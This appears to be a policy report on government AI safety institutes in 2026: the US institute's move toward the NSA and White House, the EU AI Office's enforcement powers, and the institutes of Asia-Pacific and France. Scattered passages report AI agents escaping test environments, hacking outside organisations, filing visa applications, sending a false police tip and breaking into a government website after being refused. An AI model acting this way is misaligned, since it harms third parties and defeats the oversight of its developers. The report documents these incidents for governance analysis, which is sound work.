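The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and said industry partners would attend a meeting about it the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

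By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for publication of the White House framework for testing AI models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours large companies, because they had seen a preview while the White House had largely left out open-source developers.

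The public knows the outline in the June order but not the procedure that followed from it, so outsiders cannot tell which developers have joined the framework, how much of the 30 days the government uses or what happens after a worrying result. The institute has some role in the framework, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, but the secrecy makes it hard to judge how large.

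### New name, new superiors

CAISI was renamed CAISSI under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The institute's tasks stayed the same. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now and that the order changes no statute.

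The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same day, affects the institute more. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed this set of voluntary commitments. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all three. None of these requires government testing. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked in an Associated Press interview what role government testing plays if companies are also building or hiring their own evaluators.

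On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it as "AI czar", alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

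Anthropic told the force about incidents in which its models had misused government and other systems. In one, a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Another involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder. On 9 October, the force responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, which it called "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

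The legal basis for the demand is weak. The force's statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but did not specify a penalty for companies that do not report. The four layers that Arnold & Porter describe in the accord do not include reporting to the government. The firm notes that a company that breaks a public commitment could face legal action for deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission brings such cases, and its chairman helps lead the force, so a company could not safely ignore the demand. But the demand is political and backed by general laws, and a court might not treat it as a legal duty to report.

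A week later, on 16 October, CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and breaches the operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The guidance advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security settings, and to prepare ways to stop the agents quickly. The work suggests that the institute still has a useful technical role alongside the security agencies.

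The institute's leadership has been unstable throughout. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned about three months later. The Financial Express reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director in August while remaining director of NIST. The institute still had no permanent director in early November.

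Meanwhile, control was moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the institute, according to a report in The Information that Channel NewsAsia summarised on 12 October. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the government had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI formally remains part of NIST.

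### No statute from Congress

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not established the institute in law. The closest attempt is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which the House science committee approved unanimously on 25 June. It would establish the institute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient. Roll Call reported that he proposed $100 million and an end to the bill's cap on specialist hiring, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

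Obernolte also worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on broader AI legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November Trahan was rewriting their FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

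Other members of Congress want more government testing, though not all of them would put the institute in charge. In October, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a letter from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. The senators asked for stricter testing of models for security threats and for the ability to escape from a sandbox.

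The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would make testing compulsory and assign it to the NSA. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the June order leaves out of the classified benchmark. If the bill passed, the institute would have at most a secondary role in compulsory testing.

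### Who can approve an exchange abroad

Who in Washington approves an exchange with a foreign institute depends on what the institute wants. CAISI can share published methods and work with a partner on an open-weight model, as it did with the UK institute on Kimi K3 in July. NIST can sign memoranda and research agreements, subject to the Commerce Secretary's instructions. Sharing unreleased models or confidential results also requires the developer's consent. These were the main permissions a foreign partner needed in 2024.

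The June order added the NSA. CAISSI cannot share results from the classified benchmark with a foreign partner on its own authority, because the government restricts access to classified information. The order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers but has no provision for foreign governments. It also places the models under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which could prevent a willing agency from passing on what it learns.

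The NSA has long-standing foreign partners, above all in the Five Eyes alliance, so a British tester might get a secret finding through GCHQ that CAISSI could not send directly. An institute inside a foreign standards agency or science ministry would probably have more trouble getting such findings, even if it had worked closely with CAISSI for years. The shift may therefore favour intelligence allies over countries whose links with Washington are mainly scientific.

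In theory a foreign institute could become a trusted partner, since the order does not limit the term to American organisations. But the government would have a say in the choice, and the stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Without published criteria, a foreign institute cannot know whether to apply or how to qualify.

White House officials can now intervene at every stage. Kratsios and Cairncross help run CAISSI, Clayton's force coordinates the agencies, and the White House can ask companies directly to hold back a model, as it did with British testers in the autumn. CAISSI's officials can still work out the technical substance of an exchange with a foreign partner but can no longer promise that the US government will allow it.

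### The argument over the shift

The case for giving the NSA the lead is strongest on hacking. The agency knows how hostile states attack networks, and it has secure computers and staff with security clearances. Developers would also find it harder to train their models on a secret benchmark, and keeping detailed results secret avoids giving attackers a guide. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. The institute's capacity is also limited, because it has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

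Bringing the institute's leaders into the White House is a separate change with a different justification. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that they needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press think the move could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also help the institute's findings reach people with the authority to act on them. But two White House officials had already been co-managing the institute for about six months when the coordination problems became the reason for moving its staff, so it is unclear how much a further move would help.

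Critics worry that officials close to the president could alter or soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but this is hard to check because the institute stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began to ask why in August. Regular publication would make altered findings easier to detect, and it was one of the institute's main advantages over a security agency.

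Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The June order supports part of this criticism, because its benchmark covers only cyber abilities. Testing for even the biological and chemical risks on CAISSI's own list depends on other arrangements, and may decrease if money and attention follow the order.

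Iris Liu of the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which leaves no independent expert to catch its mistakes. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The security agencies would still make the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities, though the extra reviews would take time and resources. They would be less independent of the government, because the ones Liu names already work under Defense Department contracts.

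Liu's other proposal would give NIST back a public role by having it publish the criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The usual argument for secrecy hardly applies to these criteria, because a hospital network or a foreign institute could learn how to qualify without seeing any of the benchmark questions.

The task force has not settled how far the government should rely on companies and their auditors. Scott Kupor, the personnel director who helps lead it, said on 12 October that it was considering ways for the government to verify safety claims itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor describes a possible arrangement in which private auditors report to company boards while officials can still check compliance and pursue enforcement. CAISSI has the testing experience for such checks, but it would need more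 staff and money to do them across the industry.

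## The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office is the only member of the Network that is also a regulator. It evaluates general-purpose models, as the British and American institutes do, but it can also legally require developers to provide information and access to their models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that refuse.

### Place in the Commission

The European Commission created the AI Office a few months before the AI Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) put the Office inside DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The Office develops ways to evaluate general-purpose models, investigates possible infringements and helps companies write codes of practice. It must also support the spread of AI in the European economy, so it combines oversight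 with promoting industry, as CAISI does.

The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The Office's staff investigate and prepare decisions, and the Commission adopts them. The European Parliament and the national governments wrote these powers into law together, so no single politician can remove them, but the Commission's leaders decide when to use them. Those leaders, including Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology, also have to consider relations with the United States.

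The founding decision limits what the Office can do abroad. The Office contributes to the Commission's international work on AI, but it has to coordinate with member states and follow EU positions, and the EU's diplomatic service remains responsible for foreign policy. The Office's specialists can still work directly with foreign colleagues. In July 2025 the Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part of the Network's tests of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

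The decision gives no figure for the Office's budget. Its permanent officials come from elsewhere in DG CONNECT, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for contract staff and operations. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and no laws to enforce. The non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

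The Office can also consult outside advisers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. These part-time advisers can help staff interpret difficult results, but they cannot replace a permanent testing team.

### Powers over general-purpose models

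The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 contain the powers to enforce these duties.

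Article 88 gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing these duties, so a national regulator cannot bring its own case against a model provider. Article 89 lets the Office monitor compliance and lets companies that build products on somebody else's model complain about the provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channel for these complaints and a separate tool through which a developer's staff and contractors can report problems anonymously. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk.

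The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires providers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

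Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The text on Better Regulation allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model through a programming interface or by other means, "including source code".

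In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how far that access can go. The Commission may ask for a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot record what the testers ask. On paper, this goes far beyond the black-box access that outside evaluators often get.

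The same regulation makes it harder to find experts. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months when judging whether the expert is independent. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it under contract to a developer. The Commission does not have to reject them, but a provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

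Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights taken from EU product law.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaching the main duties, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings for a fine.

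The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force days before that date. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models. It also restates the Commission's exclusive authority over these models under Article 88.

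The amendment widened the Office's role over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The Office now supervises a system when the same corporate group made both the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions that include law enforcement, border management and the courts. The amendment's preamble says that the Commission should give the Office enough permanent technical staff, but it leaves the number to the budget process, so extra staff are not guaranteed.

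### The gateway to foreign regulators

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. Its opening paragraph, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, protects intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code. The rule also covers public and national security and the integrity of legal proceedings, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. Because a developer can waive only its own interests, its consent might not be enough to release a document.

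A post on the blog of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) criticises the Act for treating public disclosure and confidential disclosure to a regulator as the same. Publication can expose a trade secret to competitors, whereas a regulator has a legal duty to protect it. The criticism is weaker for general-purpose models, since Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission an explicit right to see confidential material. The distinction matters more when information leaves the EU, because the recipient may have no legal duty to protect it.

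Article 78(5) of the AI Act permits the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign authorities under several conditions, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* gives in full.

The recipients must be "regulatory authorities of third countries". Read literally, this excludes most of the Network, including the UK institute and CAISSI, which are only evaluators. A court or the Commission might read the phrase more broadly to include public bodies that advise regulators, but the safer reading is that it covers only agencies that enforce laws.

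The EU or a member state must also have a bilateral or multilateral arrangement with the foreign partner that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". Article 78 does not define "adequate", but a partner would presumably need secure storage, binding secrecy rules for its staff, and some protection against domestic laws that could force it to publish what it received. An ordinary memorandum of understanding on joint research would probably not be enough.

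Each exchange must be "necessary" and respect any relevant international and trade agreements. The Commission would need a reason to send a particular file, so the gateway does not support a routine flow of test results. Even if all these conditions are met, the paragraph states only that the Commission "may" exchange information, so a foreign regulator has no right to demand it.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any such arrangement for AI as of early December 2026, though it could have concluded one without publicity. European medicines regulators have exchanged confidential files with foreign counterparts under similar arrangements for years, so the legal technique is familiar. The harder problem for AI is finding a partner that counts as a regulator and whose government wants to take part.

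Joint work on published methods and open-weight models does not require the gateway. Paragraph 4 also preserves existing rights to exchange information and circulate warnings, including across borders. This provision might help in an emergency, but it does not create a new right to send a company's secrets abroad.

### The first requests

Until August 2026 the Office relied mostly on persuasion. It encouraged providers to sign a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls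 the Office's approach in this period "very cooperative".

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. One set covered security, external testing and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms among the recipients, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

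By then the Office also had specific incidents to investigate. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had admitted that Claude models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Providers must report serious incidents to the Office, and Virkkunen said that both companies had done so. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

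The Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 November it sent both companies more detailed questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

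On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

A case could fail on the scope of the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the models attacked outside systems while their developers were testing them. Article 55, however, requires providers to assess and reduce risks that arise while they develop a model, and Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure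 of risk assessment during internal research. That argument seems stronger for a provider whose models are already on sale in Europe, but no court has ruled on it.

If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the Office would have little power over testing during the period when governments most want to examine a model.

### Access to Mythos

The UK institute had access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, but the EU had to negotiate for it. In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, and on 1 June the Commission confirmed "productive meetings" with the company, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*.

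The US government then became a third party to the talks. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed American permission to share the model. The White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and later relaxed the restrictions. The Commission and Anthropic also spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have.

On 10 September, three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*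 (2026).

The agreement therefore gave access to ENISA rather than to the AI Office. It came five weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand access to models under Article 92. But the Commission credited "constructive engagement", and there is no public sign that it used or threatened to use that power. Article 92 might not have been enough. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer that keeps a model away from European customers could argue that the Commission has no right to inspect it, though this argument would weaken once the developer supplied even a few organisations in Europe.

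### Testing and enforcement in one body

The incidents of summer 2026 show why an evaluator might want legal powers. A company whose agents have attacked somebody else's computers may face lawsuits, and its lawyers will probably advise it to volunteer as little as possible. If it withholds information, an evaluator that relies on voluntary cooperation can only ask again. The Office could set a deadline and penalise false answers, and both companies replied within three weeks. It is harder to know whether their replies were complete, but testing can help to check.

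The Act's most demanding duties rest largely on what providers declare about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three non-profits, including Pour Demain, ask EU leaders to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its own evaluations found. A regulator needs testers to verify the thousands of pages it would receive, and may need legal powers to get any problems they find fixed.

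The main objection, also raised in the British debate, is that developers will share less with a body that could penalize them. A company that finds a weakness in its safeguards a month before release can show it to the UK institute and get free help fixing it. If the company shows the same weakness to the AI Office, it may be supplying evidence that its risk assessment was inadequate.

The Mythos case is at most weak evidence that enforcement powers discourage developers from sharing models with regulators. Britain's evaluator had the model months before the EU did, but American restrictions caused part of the delay, and the UK institute had worked with Anthropic for years. OpenAI, which faces the same fines, had given the EU access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May. Anthropic's choice of ENISA is consistent with preferring a body that cannot fine it under the AI Act, but a cybersecurity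 agency was also the obvious place to send a model known for hacking.

Foreign institutes have clearer reasons to be careful. They usually hold confidential results because a developer agreed to provide access. If the UK institute passed such a result to the Commission, and the Commission then fined the developer, other companies might reconsider their agreements with the institute. The Commission's procedural rules offer only partial reassurance. They keep confidential documents from "other competent authorities" out of the file that an accused company can inspect, but they do not specify whether a foreign evaluator counts as one. They also allow the Commission to disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

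The US institute, which is tasked with opposing burdensome foreign regulation, also faces a political obstacle. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. CAISI could hardly send Brussels a confidential finding about an American model without White House approval.

The Commission has so far tried to keep developers talking, and one of its officials told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argued instead for using the powers "actively and early", because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Her argument is persuasive for incidents that have already harmed outsiders, since a regulator that ignores those would soon lose credibility. It is weaker when a company voluntarily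 reports a flaw and fixes it before release, because a fine would discourage other companies from reporting theirs.

The EU could reduce the conflict by limiting how the Office uses what it learns. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the EU's law on online platforms only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. A similar rule could stop the Office from using joint research results in an enforcement case without the consent of whoever supplied them. The rule would need an exception for serious and immediate danger, and developers and foreign institutes would want to know how broadly the Commission interpreted it.

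Another option is to leave early testing to a body that cannot impose fines, much as the British parliamentary committee proposed. The arrangement with ENISA comes close to this, at least for hacking. ENISA could examine a model under an agreement with the developer, while the Office reserved its formal powers for companies that refuse or mislead. As in Britain, this would require clear limits on what the two bodies could share.

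## The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and India

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and India have built institutes that are smaller than Britain's well-funded one. They cannot give developers orders, whereas the EU can enforce the AI Act. Some of these countries have AI companies, such as Mistral AI in France and LG AI Research in South Korea, but American companies make the models that have worried governments most. The institutes can examine those models before release only if the developer agrees and, since 2026, if the US government does not object.

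### Where governments put their institutes

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on software security. A council and a steering committee connect it to the rest of the government, and a secretariat with six teams does the daily work. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state research institute.

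In May 2024, Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had existed since June 2022, as the national AI safety institute. The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media. University researchers can usually publish more freely than civil servants, but they cannot commit a government to anything. A foreign partner that needs a policy decision would therefore have to go to the authority.

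Canada and Australia put their institutes inside their industry ministries. This keeps testers close to the officials who write AI policy, but those officials also have to attract AI investment. The Canadian institute opened in November 2024 and works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds and connects scientists.

France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, is a coordinating body rather than a separate laboratory. The government created it on 31 January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, leads it with the economy ministry. INESIA connects the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. All four already had staff and equipment, so France could start quickly, but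 each also has other work and priorities.

India announced its institute a day earlier and uses a "hub-and-spoke" model. A small centre under the information technology ministry's IndiaAI Mission sets the programme, and universities and other partners carry out the projects, preferably with Indian data. After consulting companies and researchers in October 2024, the ministry decided to focus on standards and identifying risks, not regulation. India is the only one of the seven outside the Network.

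| Country | Host | Start | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Unclear | About 23 (2024) |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute | November 2024 | 10–20 billion won a year (2024 plan) | At least 30 planned; 6 technical evaluators in September 2026 |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024, in a centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year | Unclear |
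| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Unclear |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025, at work since 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years | Unclear; four teams planned |
| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | January 2025 | Unclear | Unclear; draws on four existing bodies |
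| India | IndiaAI Mission, information technology ministry | Announced January 2025 | Up to 200 million rupees at first | Unclear |

The table gives the latest public figures, some of which are two years old and were only plans. They are also hard to compare because a body such as INESIA uses staff paid by other agencies. The differences are still large. Australia's budget averages about A$7.5 million a year, whereas Singapore, with less than a quarter of Australia's population, spends the equivalent of about A$11 million, according to *Red warning light*, an article from the Australian research centre ADM+S.

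Of the seven countries, only South Korea appears to have written its institute into an AI law. The other institutes exist by ministerial decision or under the general powers of their host organisations, so a government could merge, rename or close them without parliament's approval, much as the British and American governments have changed theirs.

### South Korea's legal mandate

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows, but does not require, the science minister to operate an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, health and property from AI risks, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The institute's tasks are to analyse risks, study safety policy, develop evaluation methods, work on safety technology and standards, help companies meet the Act's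 safety requirements, and take part in international exchange and cooperation on AI safety. The amended Act, published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), still covers the institute in Article 12.

Foreign cooperation is therefore part of the institute's legal mandate, which seems to be true of none of the other six institutes. But the Act has no information gateway like Article 78(5) of the EU law. The Korean institute can run joint tests and sign agreements with partners, but it would need a company's consent or some other legal basis to send them that company's confidential results.

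The Act gives the South Korean government some authority over foreign developers. Foreign AI companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative to deal with the authorities. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the science ministry. The institute advises on these duties, while the ministry can demand documents and impose fines. As enacted, the law caps those fines at 30 million won (about $22,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

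The institute has a firmer legal basis than its British counterpart but very few people to do the testing. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reports that it had six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure appears to include all staff, of whom a little over half are technical, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Even so, six people could not run the more intensive tests on several models at once. Edaily also reports that the institute has far less money and computing power than its counterparts in Britain, the United States and Japan.

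The shortage will matter more if South Korea succeeds in building frontier models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are competing in a state programme to build a national model, and the government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. It plans to spend another 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a frontier programme starting in March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the new programme should help with cybersecurity threats. The government also acknowledged that Anthropic's Mythos showed how quickly the field was moving.

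A Korean frontier model would give the institute a domestic developer whose unreleased models it might examine without American permission. Most of its counterparts have no such developer. The model would also create a conflict of interest, because the ministry that pays for the models has authority over the institute that would test them, and a critical result could embarrass the minister.

Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, describes a broader purpose for it than testing. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, an interview with 김 (2026), the director argued that AI can harm people who never use it, and that a government pushing the whole country towards AI must give citizens somewhere to take new worries. Hearing those worries does not require access to secret models, but it would compete with testing for the same small staff.

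### Australia's institute and the planned regulator

Australian ministers announced the country's institute on 25 November 2025. The industry minister promised that it would carry out technical assessments, publish research and work with foreign partners (Ayres, 2025). The institute replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that the government had expected to draft mandatory rules for AI. At the time, Australia was moving away from new AI legislation and towards advising its existing regulators.

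The Australian government released some of its briefings to ministers under freedom of information law, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). They describe the institute as a branch of the department with "no statutory powers". One of its four teams tracks new risks and another tests models. A third advises agencies and deals with foreign experts and the intelligence services, and the fourth keeps in touch with regulators and records what they do about the risks it reports. A separate body, the National AI Centre, passes the institute's findings on to businesses and the public.

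The department started international work before testing. It already had staff who dealt with foreign partners, and it planned to take part in the Network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It expected recruitment and computer purchases to take several months, and aimed to have its own testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026. According to the briefings, funding was A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30.

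Only A$3.5 million of this was for the first financial year. At a Senate hearing in early 2026, the independent senator David Pocock compared the sum with Canada's budget and with the UK institute's, which was equivalent to A$120 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute would grow and that Britain and Canada had also built theirs within government departments.

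Kate Conroy, who led work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force, runs the Australian institute. Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, that its staff include people who have worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. One of its projects, with the non-profit Gradient Institute, examines what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. One agent can pass false information or a malicious instruction to others, even if every organisation follows the rules. Another project, led by the national science agency CSIRO with help from British partners, studies how people can supervise very capable systems. Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May.

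In his speech Charlton still defended the plan to handle AI through existing regulators. An incident in June, which Australia learned about only later, changed the government's position. An experimental OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after the site had refused it access several times. cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* reports that the agent read non-public files and was able to write data to an internal server, but investigators found no sign that it had taken personal information. OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September, by email to a public mailbox.

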